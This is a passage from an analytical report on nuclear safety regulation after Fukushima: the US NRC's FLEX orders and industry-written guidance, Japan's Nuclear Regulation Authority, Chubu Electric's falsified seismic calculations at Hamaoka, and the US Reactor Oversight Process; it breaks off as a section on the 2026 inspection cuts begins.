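The inquiry also recommended that the Diet set up a permanent committee to question the regulators regularly, hear from outside experts and track the government's response to the report. The committee would have its own advisers, independent of both the utilities and the government. The Diet was also to appoint further independent commissions on unresolved subjects, such as how to dismantle the damaged reactors and what to do with spent fuel, and to lead the creation of a body that could inspect the utilities' safety and management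 on site. Members of parliament would need considerable technical help to do all this, and they could threaten the regulator's independence from politics if they began to press it about particular plants.

The Diet gave itself one regular source of information, an annual Cabinet report on what the government has done in response to NAIIC. The Diet Act requires this report, according to the Cabinet's edition for fiscal 2020. The Cabinet has nothing to report on the first and seventh recommendations, or on part of the fourth, because these were addressed to the Diet itself.

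## US safety measures after Fukushima: ordered by the regulator, specified by the industry

In March 2012, while NAIIC was still holding hearings in Japan, the NRC ordered American licensees to prepare for a similar accident. Operating plants had until the end of 2016 at the latest to be able to keep their fuel cool after an extreme event cut off all alternating current. The order did not specify pumps, generators or a timetable for using them. NEI, the licensees' trade association, specified these in a guide, NEI 12-06, which the NRC endorsed five months later. The order was legally binding, unlike a voluntary industry initiative, but the industry wrote the method for complying with it.

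### Portable equipment after the 2001 attacks

American plants already owned some portable pumps. In February 2002, five months after the terrorist attacks of September 2001, the NRC ordered licensees to plan how they would cool the reactor core and the spent fuel if an explosion or fire destroyed a large area of the plant. NEI wrote the guidelines for that order too. The NRC endorsed them in December 2006 in a letter marked "Official Use Only", which protected the plans from saboteurs but also from outside critics. (These were the measures that NISA learned about and did not pass on to Japan's utilities.)

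The 2011 tsunami disabled several reactors at once, whereas planners had assumed local damage at only one. An NRC task force reported in July 2011 that American plants posed no imminent risk, but it made 12 general recommendations. One was that every plant should be able to cope without AC power for at least 8 hours, and for 72 hours with extra equipment and training.

In December 2011 the industry proposed a more flexible scheme called FLEX, based on portable equipment. Companies began buying the equipment before the NRC required it. Power Magazine reported a suggestion that this could cost up to $2 million per reactor.

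### The orders of March 2012

The NRC issued three orders on 12 March 2012. One required reliable water-level gauges in spent fuel pools, and another required stronger containment vents at older boiling water reactors. The broadest, *Order Modifying Licenses With Regard to Requirements for Mitigation Strategies for Beyond-Design-Basis* (2012), or EA-12-049, required licensees to plan for all reactors on a site simultaneously losing all alternating current and normal access to the river, lake or sea that carries away the plant's heat.

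The NRC considered an accident like Fukushima unlikely in the United States and let the reactors keep running. But it decided that the new measures were necessary for adequate protection, which allowed it to use an exception in the backfit rule and impose them without showing that the benefits justified the cost. The order changed the licences immediately. Licensees had to submit plans by 28 February 2013, report progress every six months, and finish within two refuelling cycles of submitting the plan or by the end of 2016, whichever came first.

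The order left out the task force's coping times of 8 and 72 hours. Instead, it required licensees to be able to cope indefinitely, by whatever means suited the plant. That goal is more demanding, but an outsider can check a fixed number of hours more easily than a plant-specific analysis.

### Three phases and a spare set

The order divides the response into three phases, and the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Diverse and Flexible Coping Strategies (FLEX) Implementation Guide* (2012) explains how to carry them out.

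1. Operators first rely on installed equipment, such as batteries and pumps driven by steam from the reactor's own heat.
2. Workers then connect portable pumps and generators stored on the site.
3. Finally, equipment from elsewhere arrives to keep the cooling going until the plant recovers its permanent systems.

A site with N reactors needs N + 1 sets of the main portable equipment, so a site with two reactors would normally have three pumps, three power supplies and three sets of hoses and cables. A licensee can also buy larger units, and two pumps are enough if each can serve both reactors. The guide calls for a main and an alternative connection point, so that damage in one place does not make the portable equipment useless.

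For the third phase, licensees share two depots, in Memphis and Phoenix, which can deliver equipment to any American plant within 24 hours. The depots grew out of the industry's FLEX proposal, according to an account in Nuclear Plant Journal (2016). Plants of the newer AP1000 design need them least, because natural circulation and stored water can cool the fuel for 72 hours without alternating current. The order required AP1000 owners to prepare only for the third phase.

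### One blackout, hour by hour

NEI left each licensee to calculate how long its phases last. The example plant is invented, but its batteries last four hours at normal load, which is the legal requirement for most American plants according to Nuclear Engineering International.

| Time after power fails | Action | Phase |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The control rods drop into the core, and batteries power the instruments | 1 |
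| 30 minutes | Operators have a steam-driven pump sending stored water to the steam generators | 1 |
| 1 hour | They conclude that power will not return soon and switch off half the battery load | 1 |
| 5 hours | Workers connect a portable generator and recharge the batteries | 2 |
| 10 hours | A portable pump refills the water tank from the river | 2 |
| 24 hours | Larger equipment arrives from a depot | 3 |

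After the first hour, the batteries can run for three more hours at normal load or six at half load. If operators halve the load at that point, the batteries last until hour 7, two hours after the generator should be working. If they wait until hour 3 to switch off equipment, the batteries last only until hour 5, and any delay with the generator leaves the operators without instruments. NEI therefore told licensees to write procedures that lead to a timely decision that the blackout will be long. It also stressed the first 30 to 60 minutes, when the reactor produces the most heat and operators most need a working pump.

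At Fukushima Daiichi, operators kept the fuel cool for about 36 hours at Unit 3 and about 70 hours at Unit 2, so equipment arriving on this timetable might have saved both reactors. But Units 1 and 2 lost their batteries early in the accident, and Unit 1 lost cooling within hours. NEI's guide assumes that batteries and switchboards survive if the plant protects them as its design requires. Without them, the first phase in the example would fail at once.

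The NRC was partly responsible for this assumption because its order covered only the loss of alternating current. When the staff endorsed the guide, they recognised that damage might prevent workers from using the equipment meant for one phase, and said that workers should then move promptly to the next phase.

The guide also makes an optimistic assumption about staffing, which is that only a minimum shift is on site but everyone there can work. One answer in the NRC's *FLEX Guidance Inquiry Form* (2012), a set of industry questions about the guide, confirmed that planners need not assume the event had made any workers unavailable. Under another, stricter proposed answer, a plant with a diesel-driven pump at its water intake still had to assume that it had lost normal access to the water, even though the pump could run without alternating current.

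### What the NRC changed and checked

NEI submitted a draft of the guide in May 2012. The NRC's draft endorsement, published at the end of that month, contained exceptions and clarifications, and NEI rewrote its guide twice to incorporate many of them. The staff held 12 public meetings between December 2011 and July 2012 and received seven public comments. By the time of the final endorsement, the NRC's *Compliance with Order EA-12-049* (2012), only clarifications remained:

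- Licensees must keep their estimate of how long the first phase can last up to date as the plant changes. The estimate has to include cooling for the spent fuel and cannot count on backup sources of alternating current.
- Installed equipment that plants already relied on in a station blackout must keep meeting the NRC's existing quality guidelines.
- Portable equipment needs a maintenance and testing programme. Where no standard exists for it, licensees can follow one for similar emergency equipment, such as fire pumps.

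As with NEI 18-04, licensees could propose another method. The short final list understates the staff's influence. The staff again attached exceptions and additions when they endorsed revision 4 of the guide, issued in December 2016.

NRC staff checked compliance by auditing each licensee's plan and visiting the sites, whereas the agency had simply accepted the licensee's word on the nozzle programme at Davis-Besse. In a 2016 speech, the NRC said its next step was to inspect the completed work.

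The FLEX plans also depended on flood inspections that licensees had done at the NRC's request. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Presentation to NRC Commission on Lessons from Fukushima* pointed out that these inspections had missed serious defects. Later events revealed more than 100 deficiencies at Arkansas Nuclear One, and nearly 50,000 gallons of water flooded a building at the St. Lucie plant in Florida. An NRC audit of portable pumps would not necessarily find defects in flood barriers that a licensee's inspection had missed.

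Licensees also needed to know whether installing FLEX equipment required a safety evaluation under 10 CFR 50.59. NEI wrote guidance on this, and the NRC (2015) accepted it. Licensees did not have to apply the rule's eight tests to a change that affected only the new measures. But NRC staff warned them not to confine information to one document to limit evaluations and reporting, because a new pipe connection might also affect equipment described in the plant's safety report.

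### Industry guidance on earthquakes

On the day it issued the three orders, the NRC also asked licensees to recalculate the floods and earthquakes their sites might face. For earthquakes, plants in the central and eastern United States were to use a ground motion model from the Electric Power Research Institute, the industry's research body. The institute then decided its model needed updating. NEI sent the NRC a draft on 31 January 2013 and asked for approval by 27 February.

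The staff did not approve it, objecting that the institute had not dealt properly with uncertainty and had documented too little of its work. At a meeting in late March, the industry presented a revision that addressed much of this criticism, and asked for six more months. The NRC (2013) agreed in May, but said licensees would have to use the old model if the staff could not approve the new one by 30 August.

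In the same letter the NRC endorsed the institute's guidance for a quicker interim review. Licensees would check the installed equipment most important for cooling in the first phase of a blackout against the newly estimated earthquake. They would reinforce anything too weak while they continued the full study. Eastern plants had until the end of 2016 to finish work that did not require a shutdown, and western plants had until June 2018.

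In return, the NRC accepted later dates for the full studies, partly because both the industry and the NRC had too few earthquake specialists. The deadline for the highest-priority eastern plants moved from October 2016 to June 2017, and the deadline for the second group was extended by about two years, to December 2019. Unlike NISA, which had let TEPCO's earthquake report run late without comment, the NRC explained the delay in writing and got some reinforcement in the meantime. However, the industry had proposed both the schedule and the interim measures.

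### The vote of 2019

In a 2014 paper, NRC staff noted that licensees were choosing FLEX equipment and building storage for it while still recalculating their flood and earthquake hazards. The staff planned to link the equipment to the new estimates in a permanent rule. Their December 2016 draft would have required licensees to protect FLEX equipment against the newly estimated floods and earthquakes.

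On 24 January 2019 the commissioners approved the rule by three votes to two but removed that requirement. The NRC's *SRM-M190124A* (2019) lists Kristine Svinicki, Annie Caputo and David Wright as the majority and gives separate views from Jeff Baran and Stephen Burns. The NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019) took effect that September as 10 CFR 50.155 and turned the orders on FLEX and pool gauges into a regulation for all current and future plants. The NRC estimated the extra cost at only about $110,000 per site, because licensees had already done most of the work.

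The rule requires "reasonable protection" for the equipment, but only against events as severe as those assumed in the plant's original design. Suppose engineers designed a plant for a flood 10 feet above a reference level, and its owner now calculates that a flood could reach 14 feet. Pumps stored at 11 feet would satisfy the rule, but a 14-foot flood would submerge them.

The majority based its decision on the backfit rule. As Vietti-Cook recorded, the majority considered the 2012 orders sufficient for adequate protection and found no new information to change that view. Any further requirement therefore had to bring a substantial, cost-justified gain in safety, and the majority saw no basis for finding one. The new flood estimates came from deliberately cautious methods meant for licensing new plants, so a higher estimate did not prove that an older plant was unsafe. The NRC could still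 order changes at individual plants after reviewing their results.

The majority also dropped proposed requirements on staffing, communications, drills and parts of training. It argued that separate rules on staffing and communications could discourage licensees from developing strategies that needed neither. Drills remain in the guidance, according to the NRC's *MBDBE final rule Regulatory Analysis*.

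Jeff Baran explained his dissent in a letter to senators that May. He called the decision "a complete U-turn", because the commissioners had repeatedly and unanimously found that adequate protection required updated standards. He argued that reviews of individual plants were never meant to replace the rule, and that climate change was making old flood estimates less reliable. Beyond Nuclear's *NRC Commissioners in partisan vote slash agency rulemaking on severe accident upgrades* (2019) reported that Burns quoted Kurokawa as saying that the Fukushima accident was "manmade" and preventable.

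The campaign group Beyond Nuclear also claimed that the vote had left upgrades to voluntary compliance. That is too strong, since licensees must still have the equipment and be able to use it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Guts a Critical Safety Regulation* (2019) made a more precise criticism. Roughly two-thirds of American plants had found flood hazards beyond their original design. At Palisades in Michigan, the new estimate for intense local rain was more than 25 feet higher than the old one. The question was therefore a practical one at most plants, although these figures do not show how many would lose important equipment, because that depends on doors, barriers and the height of each room.

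The dissent has the better argument about FLEX equipment. Plants have this equipment for events that exceed their design, so if its storage can withstand only the design flood, it may fail at the same time as the systems it is supposed to replace. Bloomberg's *Disaster-Born Safety Rules Topple With Others in Trump Rollback* (2019) reported the industry's view that storing generators and pumps in concrete bunkers was enough, without redesigning plants for higher floods. That is a reasonable way to save money only if the bunkers stay dry in those floods. The majority was right that some plants would need no change, but under its decision the NRC has to justify protection plant by plant, instead of each licensee having to provide it.

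The vote is harder to call capture. Baran wrote that no stakeholder, including NEI, had told him it wanted the requirement removed. The published comments asked for more flexibility in meeting it. The result favoured licensees, but Carpenter and Moss would also require proof that the industry had sought that result before calling it capture.

### What the order and the industry each contributed

The industry's early purchases show that it would have bought portable equipment without an order. But the delays to NEI's steam generator programme suggest that it might well not have finished the work at every plant. With FLEX, each licensee had a deadline and faced enforcement for missing it, and most of the post-Fukushima improvements were in place by the end of 2016. The order also gave the staff more leverage in negotiating over the guide, because licensees needed an approved method before they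 could be confident of complying.

Having NEI write the guidance was faster and had practical advantages. Its members knew where a hose could reach a pipe, and they could agree to share depots that no single licensee would have paid for. The main drawback is that the guidance's assumptions about batteries and workers make the task easier than it was at Fukushima Daiichi. The NRC shares the blame for this because it could have written stricter assumptions into the order but chose not to. Essential measures are also less secure in guidance than in regulation, since a licensee can propose an alternative to the drills in the guide but would need an exemption to avoid a drill required by regulation.

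The NRC's rewrite of its rules under Executive Order 14300 could affect these duties, but licensees must comply with 10 CFR 50.155 until a final rule amends it. The September 2026 proposal on how the NRC sets new requirements for existing plants may matter as much as any change to that regulation. Since the 2019 vote, the NRC has had to satisfy the backfit rule before ordering a particular plant to protect its pumps from a higher flood.

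## Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority since 2012

In 2012, Japan's parliament changed the reactor law so that new safety standards would apply to existing plants too, whereas the backfit rule shields American plants from many new requirements. The same reform abolished NISA and the NSC. Their successor, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), began work that September and has been much more willing than NISA was to refuse utilities what they want. But it also accepted false earthquake calculations for the Hamaoka plant and began investigating them only after a tip-off in February 2025.

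### What parliament adopted

The NRA is an "Article 3 commission", a type of Japanese government body with its own legal powers. It is attached to the Environment Ministry, but ministers cannot tell it how to decide a licence. The prime minister appoints its chairman and four other commissioners with parliament's consent, and a secretariat does the daily work. The table compares the reform with NAIIC's main recommendations.

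| NAIIC's aim | What Japan adopted | What it left out or weakened |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | A commission outside the economy ministry | Little on paper |
| Transparency | Public commission meetings and plant reviews | Some preparatory meetings stay private |
| Professional staff | A no-return rule, and a merger with a technical support body in 2014 | The rule allowed exceptions for five years and covers only offices that promote nuclear power |
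| A single body | One regulator for safety, security and nuclear safeguards | Evacuation planning stays with the Cabinet Office and local governments |
| New rules for old plants | A duty to meet current standards | Nothing major |
| Supervision by parliament | An annual report and questions from a special committee | No further independent commissions |

The Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization, the technical support body that had run check calculations for NISA, merged with the NRA's secretariat. The merger gave the NRA many more engineers, which enabled it to do its own calculations.

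Parliament has monitored the regulator less thoroughly. The NRA must report to parliament every year, and its summary for fiscal 2025 lists 67 commission meetings but only two discussions between commissioners and people living near plants. Nobody in parliament planned to reopen the Fukushima inquiry. Shuya Nomura, the law professor on NAIIC, told Asia Pacific Initiative that NAIIC's members would have liked to return to the subject but needed legal authority to meet again.

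The NRA's power over old plants has had the clearest effect. The new standards took effect in July 2013, and every idle reactor had to pass a review against them before it could restart. Of the 54 reactors Japan had before the accident, 15 had passed and resumed operation by September 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). In 2019 the NRA refused to give utilities more time to build backup control facilities against terrorist attacks, and Kyushu Electric had to stop a reactor at its Sendai plant the following March. In November 2024 the NRA rejected an application for the first time. The owner of Tsuruga 2 could not show that the fault under the reactor was inactive, and had altered geological records.

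### Reviews as homework

Asia Pacific Initiative's follow-up inquiry criticized how the NRA used this power. In *Creating the "shape of this country"*, its chairman, Suzuki, took up a complaint by Tsuyoshi Shiina, who had worked in NAIIC's secretariat. Shiina called the new standards "homework" because, in his view, the regulator sets the operator a list of tasks, the operator completes them, and everyone treats a pass as proof of safety. He contrasted this with the American rules, which he thought set an objective, such as protecting residents in an accident, and let the licensee decide how to meet it.

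Suzuki objected to the cost and said that homework leaves little room for conversation. George Apostolakis, a former NRC commissioner, told the inquiry that the NRA had isolated itself to prove its independence, and that this explained why its rules were so strict. People in the industry said that measures agreed in public meetings did not always make sense at the plant, and that once a company had met a requirement, neither it nor the NRA saw a need to do more. Suzuki's most serious objection was that the regulator has to think of every hazard itself. If it overlooks one, it assigns no homework on it, and the operator may not prepare for it.

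Shunichi Tanaka, the NRA's first chairman, kept talks with operators formal and wanted them all to be "fully open" because he feared that people would suspect anything discussed in private. He was confident that operators "couldn't say anything peculiar" in public. Suzuki replied that no operator could ask for a cheaper or more efficient rule in that setting, when so few people trusted the industry.

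It was reasonable to make such requests difficult after NISA's unrecorded tsunami reviews. But under Tanaka's policy, an engineer may hesitate to admit in public that a required measure works badly. Suzuki wanted the NRA to borrow methods from Japan's financial regulator, which discusses future risks with each bank and asks for more than minimum compliance. His American model is less reassuring than he suggested. After Fukushima, the NRC set an objective and NEI wrote the method on the assumption that a plant's batteries would survive. The regulator still needs staff who can tell when an operator's chosen method is inadequate.

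The NRA may not always have kept to Tanaka's policy either. Suzuki cited press reports that commissioners and officials had met privately to settle a decision on volcanic ash at Kansai Electric's plants before discussing it in the public session.

### Private standards and ATENA

The NRA still relies on industry guidance. Its rules state what equipment must achieve, and its official interpretations name engineering codes that satisfy the rules. Private bodies such as the Japan Society of Mechanical Engineers and the Japan Electric Association write these codes, on committees with many members from utilities and manufacturers. The NRA carries out a technical evaluation before it accepts a new edition. Its staff question the body that wrote the code, and the commission can then accept the code with conditions, much as the NRC endorses an NEI document with exceptions. NISA had also evaluated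 some codes, but not the civil engineers' tsunami method.

A technical evaluation can establish that a test method is sound, but the operator still supplies the results. Neutrons gradually make the steel of a reactor vessel brittle, so operators keep samples of the steel inside the vessel and periodically remove some for testing. *劣化する原子力規制* (Mitsuta, 2026), a presentation for the environmental group FoE Japan, reported a complaint about Takahama 1 from citizens suing to close old reactors. They said the NRA had reviewed the vessel's condition without checking the original test data, and had let Kansai Electric alternate between plate and weld metal samples instead of removing both each time. The complaint comes from one side of a lawsuit, but the NRA did fail to check original data at Hamaoka.

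In 2018 utilities and reactor manufacturers founded the Atomic Energy Association (ATENA) to write common technical guidance and discuss it with the NRA. Its role resembles NEI's in the United States. One of its early programmes dealt with reactor ageing. The 2012 reform had limited reactors to 40 years of operation, with one possible extension of up to 20 years. Many reactors then sat idle for years waiting for their reviews, and the industry did not want those years to count towards the limit.

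The engineering argument has some merit, because the vessel of an idle reactor receives almost no neutrons, so its steel stops becoming more brittle, and the pipes no longer go through cycles of heating and cooling. But concrete and cable insulation continue to age. ATENA discussed the evidence with NRA staff at meetings in 2020 and wrote guidance on maintaining plants during long shutdowns.

The NRA published its answer that July. It pointed out that some deterioration continues while a reactor is idle, and said it could assess a plant's condition whatever its age. It added that how long Japan should use its reactors was a policy question on which it should not give an opinion. The NRA therefore gave ATENA no technical endorsement for leaving out the idle years, but it would not oppose the idea. In 2023 parliament moved the limit from the reactor law to the electricity law, under which the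 economy minister can allow extra years to make up for certain shutdowns. The NRA approved its new system of reviews for ageing reactors by four votes to one.

Mitsuta saw both the loss of the 40-year limit and a recent extension of the deadlines for anti-terrorism facilities as concessions to operators. She also complained that the NRA met ATENA repeatedly but never met critical experts or citizens' groups. The NRA can still refuse to let a worn-out reactor run, but the change made the operator's measurements more important, because a fixed age limit applies even if the data on the reactor's steel is wrong.

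### Twenty waves at Hamaoka

Hamaoka is the only nuclear plant owned by Chubu Electric, the utility for the Nagoya region. It stands on the Pacific coast above the expected source of a great earthquake in the Nankai Trough, and Chubu shut it down in 2011 at the government's request. The company applied for reviews of Unit 4 in 2014 and Unit 3 in 2015. The reviews depended heavily on the design-basis ground motion, the strongest shaking that the plant's important equipment must withstand.

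Engineers can estimate this shaking from a formula based on past earthquakes or by simulating a fault as it breaks. *Origin and Motivation of Data Fabrication of Design Basis Seismic Ground Motion* (Kamisawa, 2026) explains that the misconduct concerned the simulations. Nobody can predict exactly how a fault will break, so the simulation includes random numbers, and each run produces a different seismic wave. Chubu told the NRA at a review meeting in January 2019 that it made 20 runs for each case and chose the wave closest to their average. It compared the waves by how strongly they would shake structures that sway at different rates, in all three directions.

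In its report to the NRA of 31 March 2026, Chubu admitted that its staff had used two other methods:

1. They made many sets of 20 waves, for example 100 sets, and found the wave closest to the average in each. They then chose one set and presented it as if it were the only one.
2. They chose a wave that was not closest to the average of its set. They then replaced other waves in the set until the chosen one was.

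The first method looks almost honest, because the chosen wave really is close to the average of its set. An invented example shows the problem. Suppose the honest procedure gives an average peak of 1,000 gal, slightly more than gravity, with a standard deviation of 50 gal from one set to the next. The lowest result out of 100 sets will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations below the average, so staff who always chose the lowest would report

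1,000 − 2.5 × 50 = 875 gal.

The second method gives more freedom, because single waves vary more than the central waves of different sets.

Chubu had submitted 225 chosen waves. Its contractors' reports confirmed the first method in at least 105 cases. Employees recalled using the second in 80 cases, but the contractors' reports confirmed only three of those. The company could not yet tell for 77 cases.

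The second method began after the NRA made the review harder in May 2018, when the commission told Chubu to include A-17, a fault near the site, and to assume that earthquakes on nearby faults could begin closer to the surface. Chubu agreed, and changed the assumed depth from 8 kilometres to 5. Its staff then found no wave they considered suitable in any of the sets. They put all the waves, perhaps 2,000, into a spreadsheet, picked out those that stayed within an existing design limit, and chose one. For earthquakes in which several faults break together, they also checked their choice with the people responsible for the seismic design of the plant's equipment.

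This fits Suzuki's criticism closely. Chubu completed the work the NRA had assigned on the fault and its depth, then manipulated a step the NRA was not checking. But the reviews cannot explain the whole affair, because the first method was in use by 2012, before the new standards took effect.

The case also shows the limits of Tanaka's faith in open meetings. Chubu gave its false description in a formal review meeting, with a graph that showed the chosen wave in the middle of the other 19. The graph would not have looked peculiar even to an expert. In September 2023 the NRA accepted the resulting estimate of 1,200 gal, according to ARY News' *Japan nuclear plant operator may have underestimated quake risks*.

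### How it came to light

From August 2018, staff in the Chubu department that made the calculations repeatedly pointed out that the review documents did not describe what the department was doing. The department left the documents unchanged. Whistleblowers raised the matter in 2019 and 2021, and senior managers dismissed their concerns, according to World Nuclear News.

In February 2025 a whistleblower told the NRA that Chubu might have used different data from what it had presented. The secretariat contacted the company in May and held four meetings with it. After the first, the department assured Chubu's president that it could explain everything technically. At the fourth, on 30 October, the secretariat asked for the originals of the contractors' reports and of Chubu's written instructions to them.

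Within a month the department admitted to Chubu's compliance office that it could not reasonably explain what the reports showed. The company told the NRA on 18 December and the public on 5 January 2026. The NRA had been reviewing the plant for more than a decade, and the request that exposed the fraud required no calculation. As at Davis-Besse, the evidence was in records that the regulator could have asked to see earlier.

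Even those records were incomplete. Chubu often gave its contractors instructions by email or at meetings without a written specification. The contractors' reports left out the waves that Chubu had rejected, so investigators could not reconstruct how its staff had chosen among them.

### What followed in 2026

Jiji Press reported in *Japan NRA Blasts Chubu Electric over N-Plant Data Fraud* (2026) that the NRA's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, called the affair "a fabrication of screening data". The NRA suspended the review, and on 14 January it used its legal powers to order a full report from Chubu. The company had to report the facts by the end of March, and the causes, any similar cases and its remedies as soon as each account was ready. Inspections began on 26 January.

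On 1 July the secretariat announced that Chubu had also overwritten data after the NRA began investigating. *Chubu Electric Suspected of N-Plant Data Fraud Cover-Up* (Jiji Press, 2026) reported that Yamanaka suspected a cover-up. Nuclear Engineering International quoted him as telling reporters, "I feel there was malicious intent".

In September, a committee of outside lawyers appointed by Chubu found false explanations, concealment or other improper practices in at least 208 of the 225 cases, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). The committee could not judge the other 17 because the records were too poor. It concluded that employees had felt pressure from senior managers over delays to the restart. Chubu's president and chairman resigned, and the company decided to withdraw both applications.

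In late November Chubu gave the economy minister an improvement plan with 36 measures, and an outside committee is to check that it carries them out, according to 日本時事新聞's *中部電力、業務改善計画を経産相に提出* (2026). On 1 December Xinhua, citing Japanese media, reported that the NRA's secretariat had put the violation in the most serious of four categories. The authorities were expected to penalise Chubu before the end of the year.

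It is still unclear how far the fraud understated the danger. In March, Chubu had not established what proper calculations would have shown. The reactors were shut throughout the review, so the false figures did not put an operating reactor at risk.

### The check the NRA declined to make

The governor of Shizuoka, the prefecture where Hamaoka stands, asked the NRA in January to prevent a repetition and to reconsider how it conducts reviews. Yamanaka said on 7 January that he had no plans for now to extend the investigation to other companies, because the NRA's reviews and inspections had found no sign of similar misconduct there. FoE Japan objected that the NRA had learned of the fraud at Hamaoka from an informant, not from its own reviews or inspections. The objection is strong, and the Tsuruga case is only partly reassuring, because NRA staff there could compare altered descriptions of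 rock samples with earlier versions, while Chubu's submissions contained no such contradiction.

The dispute reached parliament on 24 November, when Kotaro Tatsumi, a Communist member, asked the NRA to do its own calculations, known in Japan as cross-checks. According to Shimbun Akahata (2026), his party's newspaper, he cited the lawyers' finding that some of the misconduct would not have happened if the NRA had done them. He also said the report showed that Chubu had feared cross-checks most. Yamanaka replied that the NRA was considering a rule requiring operators to keep important data traceable, but would not do cross-checks.

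A traceability rule would have helped at Hamaoka if it had covered the waves that Chubu rejected. But operators would still create and keep the records, and Chubu overwrote data during an official investigation. In a cross-check, NRA staff could run the same fault model with their own random numbers and see whether Chubu's 20 waves were unusually weak. Repeating a few cases that the company could not predict would probably deter most cheating, with much less work than repeating all 225.

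The NRA would still depend on operators for other things, such as surveys of the rock beneath the site. A cross-check works well against the kind of manipulation that Chubu practised, but it would not catch a mistake that the NRA and the operator share about which faults can rupture. Such a mistake was the main weakness of TEPCO's tsunami estimates.

The 2012 reform did much more to reduce capture by interest than to reduce dependence on operators' information. The NRA does not answer to the ministry that promotes nuclear power, and its rejection of Tsuruga 2 showed that it can refuse a utility something of great value. But at Hamaoka it depended on the operator's information almost as completely as NISA had. NISA often lacked the expertise to do better. The NRA has had specialists who could do cross-checks since the 2014 merger, so its continued reliance on operators' calculations is largely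 its own choice.

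## Inspections and licensee-reported indicators at US plants

The NRA relied on Chubu's account of its own calculations for years before it asked for the original records. The NRC must similarly decide how much to rely on licensees' reports and how much to inspect for itself at the 95 operating US reactors. Since April 2000, it has combined the two in the Reactor Oversight Process. Licensees report performance indicators every quarter, NRC inspectors make their own findings, and the agency uses both to determine how closely to watch each plant. In March and April 2026, the commissioners cut routine inspections by more than a third.

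### Colours and consequences

The process replaced periodic assessments that critics considered inconsistent and subjective. It covers seven areas, which the NRC calls cornerstones, ranging from preventing the events that start accidents to protecting the plant against attack. Each indicator and inspection finding gets a colour, from green for very low safety significance through white and yellow to red. A reactor with only green results gets just the baseline inspections that every plant receives. One or two white results lead to an extra inspection, and worse results lead to larger inspections and can lead to a shutdown. For 2025 the NRC put 90 reactors in the top category and five in the second, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*.

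The NRC stations at least two resident inspectors at every plant. They work there full time, watching operators, checking equipment and reading the licensee's records of problems. Specialists in engineering, radiation and security visit from regional offices. The staff often use the NRC's own probabilistic risk assessments to judge how serious a finding is, which makes them somewhat less dependent on the licensee's figures.

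Licensees report the performance indicators, which began as an industry proposal, according to the NRC's *Voluntary Submission of Performance Indicator Data* (2000). While designing the new process, the NRC met industry representatives more than ten times in 1998 and every two weeks in 1999, and held public workshops. Reporting is voluntary, but NRC regulations require any data a licensee reports to be complete and accurate. The NRC expected to inspect less in return for the data.

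Licensees calculate the indicators by following NEI 99-02. According to NRC's *Performance Indicator Guidance*, NEI and the agency produce it jointly and NEI publishes it. If a licensee and the staff disagree about what counts, they discuss the question at a public meeting, and the NRC-approved answer becomes part of the guidance. NEI (2024) counted more than 50 such questions since 2013. Licensees use NEI 99-02 every quarter, so its ambiguities become apparent quickly, which is one advantage it has over NEI 18-04.

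### Counting scrams

One indicator counts scrams, which are rapid shutdowns of a reactor. Under NEI's *Regulatory Assessment Performance Indicator Guideline* (2013), the licensee adds up the unplanned scrams of the past four quarters, automatic and manual, and adjusts for how long the reactor ran:

rate = unplanned scrams × 7,000 / hours critical.

A reactor is critical when it sustains a chain reaction, and 7,000 hours is about 80 per cent of a year. The indicator turns white above 3, yellow above 6 and red above 25. The scrams and hours in this table come from NEI's example.

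| Four quarters ending | Scrams | Hours critical | Rate | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1998 | 2 | 6,796 | 2.1 | Green |
| September 1998 | 3 | 8,592 | 2.4 | Green |
| December 1998 | 5 | 8,568 | 4.1 | White |
| March 1999 | 6 | 8,183 | 5.1 | White |

With the hours in the last row, the reactor would need eight scrams to turn yellow and 30 to turn red.

NEI left some shutdowns out of the count for good reasons. Scrams planned as part of a test do not count, though an accidental scram during a test does. NEI also excluded shutdowns ahead of a tornado or a range fire, because operators might otherwise delay them to protect their figures. If a reactor runs for fewer than 2,400 hours in the year, the licensee reports the raw numbers but no rate, because a rate based on so few hours can mislead. A reactor that ran for 2,000 hours and scrammed twice would have a rate of 7, just inside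 the yellow band, but would get no colour.

More seriously, a scram reveals only a fault that has already disturbed the plant. A corroding reactor head, or a backup pump that would fail in an earthquake, may cause no scram for years. Another indicator tracks leakage from the cooling system, but only leakage that the plant has traced to a source. It did not cover the leak that corroded through the reactor head at Davis-Besse, because nobody had traced it.

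Almost every indicator is now green. According to the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), the average number outside the green band each year was 86 per cent lower in 2015–2024 than in 2000–2014. That is mostly good news, but an indicator that is green nearly everywhere does little to help the NRC decide where to look. NRC staff began a full revision of the indicators in 2025. The industry told the staff that they already had access to enough plant data without new indicators, and the staff soon turned to reviewing the inspections instead. Commissioner Bradley Crowell called this "a missed opportunity" in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*.

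### The industry's own inspectors

The utilities also inspect one another. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, because they saw that a bad accident at one company's plant could close everyone's. About every two years, INPO evaluates each plant with a team that includes staff on loan from other utilities. The team compares the plant with the best in the industry, so it can criticise practices that break no regulation.

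INPO can't fine a licensee or revoke its licence, so it relies on embarrassment and financial pressure. It rates each plant, and the utilities' chief executives learn one another's ratings at private meetings. The utilities' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums. Peer pressure can still be slow to work. In 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO had criticised the plant for years, but its criticism helped to force out the company's leaders only after the NRC had acted.

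INPO keeps its evaluations confidential so that plant staff will speak frankly. Under an agreement between the two bodies, NRC staff can read the evaluations, usually at the plant, but the agency does not normally keep copies, which it might have to release. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold other INPO reports from a campaign group. People outside the industry and the NRC therefore have little way to judge how strict INPO is.

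INPO staff helped write NEI 99-02, and licensees long used INPO software to enter their indicator data. Crowell considered INPO's work a complement to NRC inspection, not a replacement. In their 25 March 2026 decision, the commissioners told NRC staff to consider, after an assessment due in December 2028, whether the agreement with INPO needs updating.

### The cuts of March 2026

In February 2026 NRC staff proposed cutting baseline inspection by 38 per cent. The hours below are per site per year, and the total before the change is based on a site with two pressurised water reactors.

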